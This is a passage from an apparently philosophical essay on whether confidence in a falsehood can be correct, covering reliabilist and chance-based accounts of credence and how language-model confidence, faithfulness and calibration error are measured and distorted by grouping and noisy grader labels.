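He shows that Dunn's approach and Tang's count the same credences as justified, given this change and if processes are described by the grounds they use. His main objection is that neither approach explains why we should want justified credences. A credence could match many quantities, such as the proportion of people with the same evidence who have formed any opinion on the question, but matching that proportion wouldn't make the credence better. The two approaches still need to explain why matching the objective probability matters.

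Pettigrew answers that a credence is justified if, given its ground, no other credence has noticeably better expected accuracy, calculated with objective probabilities. If we measure accuracy with the Brier score, or any other continuous, strictly proper measure, the credence with the best expected accuracy is the one that equals the objective probability. He therefore agrees with Dunn and Tang about which credences are justified, but for a different reason, which is that matching the objective probability is the best way to be accurate given the evidence.

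This seems to be the right explanation, but it makes matching a means of getting close to the truth. If Nadia's credence of 0.7 matched the objective probability given her guidebook, she used the best available means and still ended up some way from the truth. Rosa's belief about the shop was justified in much the same way, and it was still incorrect.

Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, also bases reliability on accuracy. He scores a credence by its average accuracy across situations relevantly similar to the person's own. Suppose it rains in one of two such situations. The average Brier penalty is 0.41 for a credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.34 for a credence of 0.2. A credence of 0.5 has the lowest average penalty, 0.25. In general, the most reliable credence in a proposition equals the share of the relevant situations in which it is true.

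Beddor uses this measure to assess people's starting credences, before they have any evidence, and assesses their responses to evidence separately. Suppose you start with a credence of 0.5 in rain and look out of the window, and what you seem to see is right 90% of the time. The most reliable response available to you is to move to 0.9 if it looks rainy and to 0.1 if it doesn't. A process that always gave full credence to the truth would be more reliable, but you can't follow it, because you would have to respond differently to the same evidence depending on whether it was raining.

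He argues that Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew all allow fully justified credences to break the laws of probability. On his own view, someone with a credence of 1 in a truth and 0.1 in its negation has one perfectly reliable credence, but her credences as a whole could be more reliable. The most reliable set of credences always obeys those laws.

Tang's account lets us count Nadia's credences about other museums, so her 0.7 may be a perfect match. Beddor's measure considers only how often this museum is open across different situations. If its Monday closing is so well established that it is closed in all of them, the most reliable credence is 0. Her 0.7 would then fall short of the ideal, though it might still be justified, because Beddor suggests requiring only as much reliability as a person can achieve. Whether a credence in a falsehood can be a perfect match therefore depends partly on whether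 we compare it with other propositions or only with the same proposition in other situations.

### Chance as the counterpart of truth

Alan Hájek's proposal does not need groups. In an unpublished paper that Tang and Dunn both discuss, he argues that credence aims at objective chance just as belief aims at truth. The objective chance of an event is how likely the world makes it, regardless of what anyone thinks. If a bent coin has a 60% chance of landing heads on the next toss, a credence of 0.6 in heads is exactly right, even if the coin then lands tails.

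This is a much closer parallel to the truth norm than calibration is. It applies to one credence at a time, and it has both features we wanted from a norm for credences: whether a credence is correct depends on the world, and a careful thinker can fail but isn't bound to. Someone who doesn't know the coin is bent may reasonably have a credence of 0.5, and she will be wrong in the way Rosa was wrong about the shop.

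Tang considers a related view on which a credence is *justified* if it comes from a process that tends to match the chances. In one of his two objections, everything Jack asserts has a chance of either 1 or 0, though we don't know this. Because Jack tells the truth 60% of the time, a credence of 0.6 in each assertion is justified, but it never matches the chance. This is a good objection to a theory of justification, but Hájek can accept it because he is describing what credences aim at, and a justified attitude can miss its aim.

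Tang's other objection concerns an omniscient being who gives every truth a credence of 1 and every falsehood a credence of 0. If a fair coin is about to land heads and the being is certain that it will, its credence doesn't match the chance of 0.5, but it would be strange to count this against the being. Tang grants that one could avoid the problem by denying that claims about an open future are true or false yet, but that view is controversial. The objection also works against Hájek's proposal, because if the aim were to match the chance, the being's certainty in a truth would be a failure and it would do better if it knew less.

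The proposal has more trouble with the past. On some prominent views of chance, which Tang attributes to David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer, an event that has already happened has a chance of 1, and one that failed to happen has a chance of 0. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and covers it before you can look. Your credence of 0.5 in heads was correct while the coin was in the air. It became incorrect when the coin landed, although you learned nothing that should have changed it. The only correct credence is now 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. For settled matters, then, matching the chance is the same as matching the truth value.

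On the same views, every event in a deterministic universe has a chance of 1 or 0, so the problem could apply to future events as well. Tang notes that other philosophers, including Barry Loewer and Carl Hoefer, argue that events can have chances between 0 and 1 even in such a universe. If they are right, the problem doesn't extend to future events, but it doesn't follow that the landed coin still has a 0.5 chance of being heads.

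A defender of chance could use the chance from just before the toss. Your credence of 0.5 would then stay correct while the coin is covered. But it would also stay correct after someone lifted the cover and showed you tails, and becoming certain of tails would be incorrect. To avoid this, the standard has to take account of what you have seen, which makes it something like Tang's probability given a ground. Correctness would then be very close to justification, which is what the comparison with truth was supposed to avoid.

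In 2012, Pettigrew defended the view that credences aim at objective probability, but he later came to think it had been decisively refuted. Even if it hasn't been, the view is least helpful on questions whose answers are already settled, which is where people most often want a standard for confidence. These include Ida's question about Darwin and most factual questions that anyone might ask a language model.

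### When a falsehood can be a perfect match

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow, and it stays dry. If the chance of rain was 0.7, her credence was exactly right on Hájek's proposal. It can also belong to a perfectly calibrated set, since perfect calibration requires 30% of the days to which she gave 0.7 to be dry. Her credence can also come from a perfectly reliable process, on Dunn's account, or fit her evidence exactly, on Tang's.

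Nadia's credence about the museum can meet all of these standards except matching the chance. The museum's hours were already fixed, so the chance that it was open was 0, and only a credence of 0 would have matched. Anyone who calls her 0.7 fully successful has to compare it with credences about other museums, and so has to say which museums count.

Calibration does not excuse certainty in a falsehood. A person is perfectly calibrated only if every proposition to which she gives a credence of 1 is true, so for credences of 1, calibration requires the same thing as the truth norm.

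## What counts as a language model's confidence

Researchers who measure a language model's confidence get a number, but they may not know whether it reflects a credence. They can also obtain the number in several ways, which can give different results for the same answer.

### Three measures

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each *token* (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

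In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) describe three ways of assigning a degree of confidence to a language model. Researchers can use token probabilities, for instance by asking the model whether it is true or false that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and taking the probability of "True". They can ask it who directed the film 100 times and count how many answers agree. Or they can ask the model how confident it is and take the number it writes.

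Suppose a model gives "David" a probability of 0.5 as the first word of its answer, and then gives "Fincher" a probability of 0.96 as the next. The probability of this exact wording is 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48. But the model can also give the same answer in other words, such as "It was Fincher", and over 100 attempts it names Fincher 80 times. When someone asks how confident it is, it writes "95%". Its confidence in the answer is 48%, 80% or 95%, depending on the measure.

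The 48% and the 80% differ only because of wording. If we added up the probabilities of all the answers that name Fincher, we would get about 80%. The 95% is harder to relate to the others because the model generates it at random, like its other text, and might answer "90%" if asked again.

The share of agreeing answers also depends partly on the model's *temperature*, a setting that users can often change and that controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens over unlikely ones. If a question has two possible one-word answers, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, the more likely answer appears about 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 60% of the time at a temperature of 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which developers trained the model, typically 1, and sampling from all the tokens instead of only the most likely ones. This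 removes the distortion, but they think we would still need a reason to believe that the spread of answers reveals a credence.

### Word probabilities and belief

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains why it is a mistake to treat the probability a model gives a word as a degree of belief. In the first phase of training, a model predicts each next token in a huge collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts it to reduce its average logarithmic penalty. This penalty is strictly proper, so training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies with which tokens follow one another in the text. A probability of 0.7 for a word is therefore an estimate that the word comes next in 70% of similar passages.

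Suppose eight in ten passages beginning "Bulls get angry when they see the colour" continue with "red". A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated about the next word, but the sentence it will probably produce is false, because the cape's movement provokes the bull, not its colour. Aboulalaâ points out that a word coming next and a statement being true are different events, and that calibration about one does not imply calibration about the other.

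The probability of a word can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the facts. If the passage began "It is a myth that bulls get angry when they see the colour", "red" might be even more likely, although the whole sentence would be true. After "Once upon a", the word "time" is almost certain, but "Once upon a time" is not a claim. Aboulalaâ adds that later training, which rewards the responses people prefer, makes models overconfident even about which word comes next.

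A model may still have beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model could represent which claims are true because this helps it predict text. They compare this to evolution, which favoured humans who left more descendants and, as a by-product, led humans to track the truth about some things. They think sceptics who argue that a language model can't really know anything because it only predicts sequences are confusing a system's goal with how it achieves that goal.

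Word probabilities might seem closer to belief when the question is yes-or-no. Suppose someone asks a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it assigns the following probabilities to the next word.

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| Other words for yes, such as "sure" | 0.15 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.10 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| "Unsure" | 0.05 |
| Irrelevant words, such as "triangle" | 0.03 |

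If the model's credence were the probability of "Yes", it would be 0.55. Keeling and Street reject this because "sure" would mean the same thing. Adding up the probabilities of all the words for yes gives 0.70, but the words for no add up to only 0.10, so the model's credences in the claim and its negation would sum to 0.80, when the laws of probability require them to sum to 1. Counting only the words for yes and no gives 0.70 / 0.80, or about 0.88, but this ignores "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.12 for "probably" with 0.70 for yes. Rewording the question can also change all of these numbers.

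These objections show that none of the three figures is identical to the model's credence. They are weaker against the claim that one of the figures roughly measures it. Sophia's bets on the weather in Vienna also measured her credence imperfectly, but we had other reasons to think that she had one.

### Whether there is a credence to measure

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean this literally. They consider it plausible, but unproven, that models have credences. They also argue that, even if models do, the usual methods of measuring those credences may not track them.

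They defend the literal reading by arguing against two alternatives. Researchers attribute confidence to models in many claims that are not about which word comes next, so talk of a model's confidence can't just be shorthand for word probabilities. Many of these researchers also want models to be honest about their own internal states, and worry that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry would make no sense if they cared only about calibration, so talk of confidence can't just refer to usefully calibrated numbers either.

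Some researchers who attribute beliefs or confidence to a language model may not mean it literally, as Keeling and Street allow. In the blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica imagines a speaker whose audience objects to the word "beliefs" and then to a series of replacements, including "subjective distributions" and "pseudo-probability representations". She explains in the comments that "belief distribution" is the conventional name for the probabilities one elicits from an agent facing a decision. Someone who uses the word this way need not think that a model believes anything.

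The best evidence Keeling and Street consider on whether the credences exist comes from *probes*, small separate programs that researchers train to read a model's internal activity. Some probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence the model is processing is true, so the model's internal states carry information about truth. But Keeling and Street point out that the states would also carry this information if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. Even if the states are more like beliefs, they may not come in degrees as credences do.

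Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for telling whether an internal representation is belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs, most of the beliefs we read from the representation are true, or the credences have a good strictly proper score.
- **Coherence:** the beliefs are roughly consistent, or the credences roughly obey the laws of probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change the result.
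- **Uniformity:** the model represents truth in the same way across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the representation helps determine what the model outputs.

They argue that a probe can easily seem to succeed if researchers check only one of these. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did very well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original data but was not truth.

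Later results are more favourable. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four conditions. Large models did well on accuracy, and altering their internal activity along the direction a probe had identified reliably changed their behaviour. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, which matters for the suggestion that the states might be desires, because coherence is the condition that would best distinguish beliefs from desires. Desires can guide behaviour too, but there is nothing odd about wanting two incompatible things.

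*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) comes closer to measuring credences. It treats a probe's output as the probability a model gives to a statement being true, which amounts to a fourth measure of confidence. In 12 models, the researchers compared the probabilities of pairs of statements with those of conditionals joining them. The probabilities were rarely perfectly consistent, but they usually needed only small adjustments to become so, with median adjustments between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. This is some evidence that the models have states that come in degrees. But the researchers trained their probes on statements already labelled as true, false or neither, so the degrees may partly reflect the probe instead of the model.

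### Is the accuracy condition a truth norm?

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition helps us decide whether a model has beliefs at all. It resembles a truth norm for a whole system of beliefs, since it requires many of them to be true. But the truth norm applies to beliefs whether they are true or false. Rosa's belief about the shop was still a belief even though it was incorrect. If a model's internal states had no connection with the truth, we should conclude that they were not beliefs, so the truth norm would not apply to them.

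The accuracy condition is related to Donald Davidson's principle that we can interpret other people only if we assume that most of their beliefs are true. If we don't understand a speaker's language, we begin with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. The speaker can still have many false beliefs about less obvious matters, such as monetary policy. Similarly, the accuracy condition covers only questions whose answers we know and expect the model to know. A model could satisfy it while being 70% confident of many falsehoods about other things.

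Herrmann and Levinstein also have practical reasons for requiring accuracy. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, since a model trained on misleading text could have very inaccurate beliefs that fit its evidence. They decided against this because reasonableness is harder to test, and because true beliefs are what would explain a model's success. One could turn their accuracy condition into a norm by adding that the representations have the *function* of being true, as Velleman says of beliefs. But their argument requires only that truth help to explain what the model can do, which doesn't imply that a particular false belief is a failure.

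### Whether the answers mean anything

A model's stated confidence might not be about any proposition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, that language models have no such intentions, and that a model's answers therefore mean nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, meaning the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that what she said was false, so her intention seems to determine what "bat" means. If a model produced the same sentence, nothing would determine whether it was about an animal or sports equipment. They extend this to all words, because words get their meanings from conventions and a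 speaker's intentions help settle which conventions apply. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider one reply, which they attribute to Cappelen and Dever and to Mandelkern and Linzen, that a speaker can rely on other people's use of a word. We can refer to Aristotle without having met him, and perhaps a model can refer to Fincher in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that someone's intention still has to settle which meaning an ambiguous word has. This is a good answer when a model produces a sentence about a bat unprompted, but less convincing when a person has just asked who directed *Fight Club*, because her question has already settled which film is meant. In discussing the word "tall", Hattiangadi and Schoubye explicitly set aside cases in which a model's output piggybacks on a user's prompt.

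Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument succeeds, researchers can still test a model's calibration. The argument would show only that the model had not made a claim of its own. A tester can read the answer as an ordinary English sentence and check whether that sentence is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs.

### Fitting the facts and fitting the model

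A stated confidence can succeed by fitting the facts, either because it is close to the truth value of the answer or because it belongs to a well-calibrated set of stated confidences. It can also succeed by matching the model's internal state, regardless of the facts, which researchers call *faithful calibration*.

A stated confidence can be faithful or accurate without being both. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 95 times out of 100 and states a confidence of 95%. That confidence is faithful but very inaccurate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls such errors "honest mistakes". If the model instead gave a right answer only 60 times out of 100 and still stated 95% confidence in it, that confidence would be close to the truth but unfaithful.

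Most work on faithfulness uses the share of agreeing answers as the measure of internal confidence. It then compares this with how confident the model's wording sounds to people, on a scale from 0 to 1. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores a response as

faithfulness = 1 − average gap between expressed and internal confidence.

It gives the example of a model that writes that Obama is an American politician, "possibly born in 1961". Suppose the model states his profession with certainty and its internal confidence in that claim is 1, while for the birth year its expressed confidence is 0.5 and its internal confidence is 0.9. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the response scores 0.8. The year is correct, but a wrong year with the same confidence levels would have produced the same score.

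A simple average over many responses could give too high a score to a model that always sounds certain, if it happened to be internally confident about most questions. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) therefore uses a score that accounts for how internal confidence is distributed, to compare models more fairly.

Developers can also train for faithfulness without telling the model which answers are right. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia, de Souza and colleagues (2025) did this with light additional training, and greatly reduced the gap between models' internal uncertainty and the confidence of their wording. They warn that training for ordinary calibration, which does require information about correctness, may discard what the model originally believed. Their approach relies on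 earlier training to make the beliefs true.

Yona and colleagues think faithfulness should be easier to achieve than freedom from error, because a model already contains everything it needs to be faithful. But the confidence that its words should match also depends on the temperature, which the user can change. In the example with two possible answers, a stated confidence of 70% would be faithful at a temperature of 1 and overly cautious at 0.5, although the model's internal workings were the same. Researchers therefore have to choose a temperature before they can judge whether a model is faithful.

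Yona and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to imitate the style of faithful uncertainty. It could learn to sound doubtful whenever a question is about something obscure, without using information about its own state. Its wording might then match its internal confidence on most test questions only because models tend to be unsure about obscure things. Similarly, Halim's confidence in sunshine could have been well calibrated if he had lived in a sunny enough town.

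### If models have no credences

Even if language models have no credences, their stated confidence could still fit the facts. We can check whether a weather service's forecasts are well calibrated without supposing that its computer believes anything. Keeling and Street similarly argue that if people only want a language model's numbers to help them decide how much to rely on an answer, it doesn't matter whether there are credences behind those numbers.

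Part of the idea of faithfulness would remain too. According to Yona and colleagues, a model's statement that it is confident should mean that it would probably give the same answer if asked again. We can test this prediction about its behaviour by asking again. Calling the model honest when the prediction succeeded would be misleading, because honesty involves saying what one thinks, but the prediction would still be useful.

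No norm of belief follows from either kind of success. The truth norm sets when a *belief* is correct, and Joyce's norm sets how a rational person should judge her *credences*. If the weather computer gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, it has not violated either norm, because it has no beliefs or credences. If it rains on only 40 of 100 days with a 70% forecast, the forecasts are bad, and the people who run the service should fix them because others rely on them, not because the computer has a duty to believe the truth.

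If beliefs are correct when they fulfil their function, perhaps a language model's probabilities are correct when they do what training shaped them to do. The first phase of training shapes them to match the frequencies of words, so by that standard, giving "red" a probability of 0.8 in the sentence about bulls was exactly right. Later training could reward calibrated answers instead, but the standard would then be calibration, and developers would have set it by choosing the reward.

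Even if a language model has no credences, the norms for credences would still apply to the people who use it. The guidebook that gave Nadia her figure for the city's museums had no credence about any of them, but she formed one by relying on it. If she had instead adopted a language model's stated confidence of 70%, we could ask the same questions about her credence.

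## How a calibration test uses truth

Anyone who adopts a language model's stated confidence of 70% as her own credence will want to know how often the model is right when it gives that figure. Researchers measure this with a calibration test. The test depends on their verdicts about which answers are right, but it may not treat confidence in a false answer as a mistake.

### From questions to a calibration error

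A test needs only two things for each answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain: a confidence and a verdict on whether the answer is right. Suppose researchers want to test a model on 1,000 factual questions. They would usually go through these steps:

1. They ask the model each question and record its answer.
2. They obtain a confidence in each answer, for example by asking the model for a number.
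3. They label each answer right or wrong.
4. They sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
5. They compare the average confidence in each group with the share correct.

Only the labels depend on the facts. If a question has a short answer, a program can check whether the model's answer matches a reference answer the test's designers wrote. If the answer is computer code, the program can run it to see whether it works. Researchers also use a second language model as a grader. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the grader classified each response as a refusal, a correct answer (including unambiguous synonyms), or an incorrect answer. Responses that offered several conflicting candidates counted as incorrect. A human annotator who labelled samples of the same responses agreed with the grader on 98% to 100% of them, depending on the type of question.

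The usual summary of the comparison is the *expected calibration error*. If there are *N* answers in total and *n* of them in a given group, it is the sum over all groups of

(*n* / *N*) × |share correct − average confidence|.

The vertical bars mean we ignore whether the gap is positive or negative. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 answers have an average confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are right, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 55% of them are right. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

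### What grouping can hide

The result can depend on how researchers divide the predictions into groups. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted how often it rained in Niamey, Niger, against the forecast probability over three months. The plots looked drastically different with nine, ten and eleven groups. The choice often matters less in large tests. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recalculated one model's calibration error on non-English questions with different numbers of groups, and with ten or more it stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%.

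Grouping can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 1 and another 50 with confidence 0.92, and 48 of each 50 are right. If all 100 answers are in one group, the average confidence and the share correct are both 0.96, so the calibration error is 0. If each 50 is its own group, the model is overconfident by 0.04 in the first and underconfident by 0.04 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.04. This is why *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes calibration within groups as a weaker notion than calibration itself.

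Smaller groups hide less miscalibration, but chance affects their results more. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 in each of ten answers, and each has an independent 70% chance of being right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but exactly seven answers will be right only about 27% of the time, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy will be about 0.11. With 1,000 answers in the group, the average gap falls to about 0.01. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so chance gaps in different groups don't cancel out, and a test with few answers tends to make a well-calibrated model look worse than it is.

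Dimitriadis and colleagues use a method that chooses the groups automatically. It sorts the forecasts by probability and merges neighbours until the observed frequency never falls as the probability rises. This makes the groups reproducible, but in a small test the observed frequencies still depend heavily on chance.

No choice of groups can fix the weakness we saw in the forecaster who always announced a 20% chance of rain. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that a model can do the same by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), the calibration error can also be deceptively low when a model's confidence varies only a little, if that narrow range happens to include the model's accuracy.

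### Two models with seven right answers

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right. Model A, the one from our original example, has a confidence of 0.7 in every answer. Model B has a confidence of 0.9 in each right answer and 0.1 in each wrong one. A model might have such low confidence in its own answer if it had to answer even when it was mostly guessing.

| | Model A | Model B |
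|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the seven right answers | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Confidence in the three wrong answers | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Model A's calibration error is 0 because seven of its ten answers at 0.7 are right. All of model B's answers at 0.9 are right and all of its answers at 0.1 are wrong, so its confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.1 in both groups. But each of B's figures is 0.1 from the truth value, so its Brier score is 0.1² = 0.01. A's figures are 0.3 from the truth value seven times and 0.7 from it three times, so its Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. B is therefore closer to the truth on every answer but worse calibrated.

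A formula that Murphy published in 1973 explains how this is possible. It splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Murphy called the first part "reliability", which is confusing because a higher value is worse. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, sets out how to calculate each part when all the answers in a group have the same confidence:

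- **Miscalibration** is the average of (share correct in the group − confidence)², with each group counting in proportion to its size.
- **Resolution** is the average of (share correct in the group − overall share correct)², with the same weights.
- **Uncertainty** is the overall share correct multiplied by the overall share wrong.

Both models have an overall share correct of 0.7, so their uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A has only one group, and its share correct equals the overall share, so A's resolution is 0. B's groups have shares correct of 1 and 0, so its resolution is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

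| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.01 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.01 |

B loses 0.01 because its figures are slightly too cautious, but gains 0.21 because they separate right answers from wrong ones. Dunn's refinement score for the doctors' diagnoses equals uncertainty minus resolution, so it combines the last two parts.

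Siegert shows that we can also think of miscalibration as the amount by which the Brier score would fall if we replaced each confidence with the share correct in its group. For B, we would replace 0.9 with 1 and 0.1 with 0, and the score would fall from 0.01 to 0. Ten answers are far too few to justify such a correction in practice, but with thousands it would be easy to make. A correction of this kind wouldn't help A, because A's ten answers all have the same confidence and would all get the same new one. In a guide to checking forecasts, Zhu and Ebert say more generally that statistical correction can remove miscalibration but can't improve resolution.

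The conflict between the two models does not depend on squaring. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits into parts of these three kinds. On the logarithmic score, for example, A's average penalty is about 0.61 and B's is about 0.11.

The uncertainty part of the Brier score can differ between language models even when they answer the same questions. Each model's confidence concerns its own answers, and different models may get different questions right. Two weather forecasters in the same city, by contrast, face the same rainy days, so they have the same uncertainty. Suppose model C gets all ten questions wrong, with a confidence of 0.4 in each answer. Its calibration error is 0.4, but its uncertainty is 0 and its Brier score is only 0.16, which is better than A's. *Beyond the Final Layer* reports a real mismatch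 in the same direction: one model's answers in Chinese had the worst calibration error of any language tested, but nearly the best Brier score of the languages other than English. The paper advises against interpreting either figure when a model does no better than chance.

### What the test assumes about truth

A calibration test could depend on three assumptions about truth: that the model's answers can be right or wrong, that the labels are right, or that confidence is well calibrated only when the answer is true. People can easily confuse these assumptions because all three connect calibration with truth.

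A calibration test needs answers that can be right or wrong, because it compares stated confidence with the share of answers that are correct. If a model writes a poem and states a confidence of 70%, we can't test its calibration until someone specifies what claim the 70% applies to, such as that the poem is a sonnet.

A calibration test also requires accurate labels, or at least an accurate count of the correct answers in each group. If a grader rejects one right answer and accepts one wrong answer in the same group, the share marked correct doesn't change, and neither does the calibration error. If the mistakes don't balance, the test compares the model's confidence with how often the grader accepted its answers, which may differ from how often they were true.

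But a set of answers can be well calibrated even if some of them are false. Three of model A's ten answers are false, and its calibration error is 0. If all ten had been true, its calibration error would have been 0.3. It makes no difference which three are false, because the formula uses only the number of right answers in each group.

Some tests include falsehoods on purpose. For *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true. They used each question twice, once with the correct answer and once with a randomly chosen incorrect one. Unless a model could tell every true answer from every false one with certainty, it could be perfectly calibrated on this test only by having some confidence in false answers.

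*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two extreme cases in which a model answers every question with 0% confidence. If all its answers are wrong, its calibration error is 0. If they are all correct, its calibration error is 100%. So calibration error doesn't measure how many of a model's answers are true.

The test does treat A's three false answers as failures, as a defender of the truth norm might object, since it labels them "wrong". But the label applies only to the answers. Researchers can regard these as mistakes and still find nothing wrong with A's confidence of 0.7, just as we can say that a doctor's best guess was mistaken without saying that she was too confident in it. The calibration error doesn't show whether the confidence was also mistaken.

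The exception, as before, is a confidence of 1, since a finite set of such answers is calibrated only if all of them are right. An endless series can be calibrated even if some answers are wrong. If only the 10th, 100th and 1,000th answers, and so on, were wrong, the share correct would still approach 1. The truth norm would count an outright belief in any of those wrong answers as incorrect. A confidence of 0 is calibrated only if all the answers are wrong or, in an endless series, if the share correct approaches 0.

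In practice, tests are even more lenient, because they usually group answers at confidence 1 with answers at 0.92. In the earlier example, two of the 50 answers at 1 were wrong, but underconfidence in the rest of the group hid this. A low calibration error therefore doesn't guarantee that every answer at 1 is correct.

### When labels are wrong

Suppose a model is right about 90% of the answers in which it has a confidence of 0.9, but a careless grader flips 10% of the labels at random. The grader accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so the observed share correct is

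0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The model is perfectly calibrated, but it looks overconfident by 0.08. The effect depends on how many answers are really right.

| True share correct | Observed share correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.10 |

These errors could even reverse our comparison of the two models. Suppose a much larger test in which A and B have the same confidence figures and the same proportions of right answers as before. The share of A's answers marked right would be about 0.66, so A would appear overconfident by 0.04. B's answers at 0.9 are all right, but only 90% of them would be marked right. Its answers at 0.1 are all wrong, but 10% of them would be marked right. B would therefore appear perfectly calibrated, but only because of the grader's errors.

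Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give a general formula for such cases. If a grader accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and a fraction *b* of right ones, then

observed share correct = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × true share correct.

Asking more questions doesn't remove this bias, because the grader keeps making the same kinds of error. A majority vote among several graders can reduce it but doesn't generally eliminate it. For example, if three graders each flip 10% of the labels independently, the majority will be wrong about 2.8% of the time, so if 90% of the answers are right, about 88% will be marked right.

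If researchers know *a* and *b*, they can reverse the formula to recover the true share of correct answers. In our example, (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.9. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the same correction for human graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating a language model grader's error rates by comparing its verdicts with human labels on some of the answers. One of its examples is a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. By the formula, this grader overstates the share of correct answers when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is above 75%.

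Developers can make a model's calibration worse by adjusting its confidence to fit bad labels. Hanada and Futami tested this on models that make predictions from tables of data, using simulated graders who made mistakes. On a dataset about income, the calibration error was 6.6% before adjustment and 9.2% after they adjusted confidence to fit the graders' average verdicts. When they corrected for the graders' error rates first, the calibration error fell to 0.8%.

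Their correction assumes that a grader's error rates are the same at every level of confidence. It could fail if, for example, a grader accepted wrong answers more often when they were confidently worded.

Labelling errors are often far from random. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) asked people to check labels produced by exact match, which accepts an answer only if its wording matches a reference answer. Exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. At the same error rates, it would accept only about 52% of the answers in a group where 90% were correct.

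Feng and colleagues found that these errors can change which method of calculating confidence seems best. For one correct answer, the model's stated confidence was 1, while an adjusted figure was 0.72. Exact match marked this answer as wrong, so the Brier penalty was 1 for the stated confidence and about 0.52 for the adjusted figure. With the correct label, the penalties would have been 0 and about 0.08. Across all 141 answers, the adjusted figures had a better Brier score than the stated ones by 0.239 with exact-match labels, but a worse one by 0.103 with human labels. In a second set of questions, the stated figures again did better with human labels, but the difference was only 0.017 and could have been due to chance.

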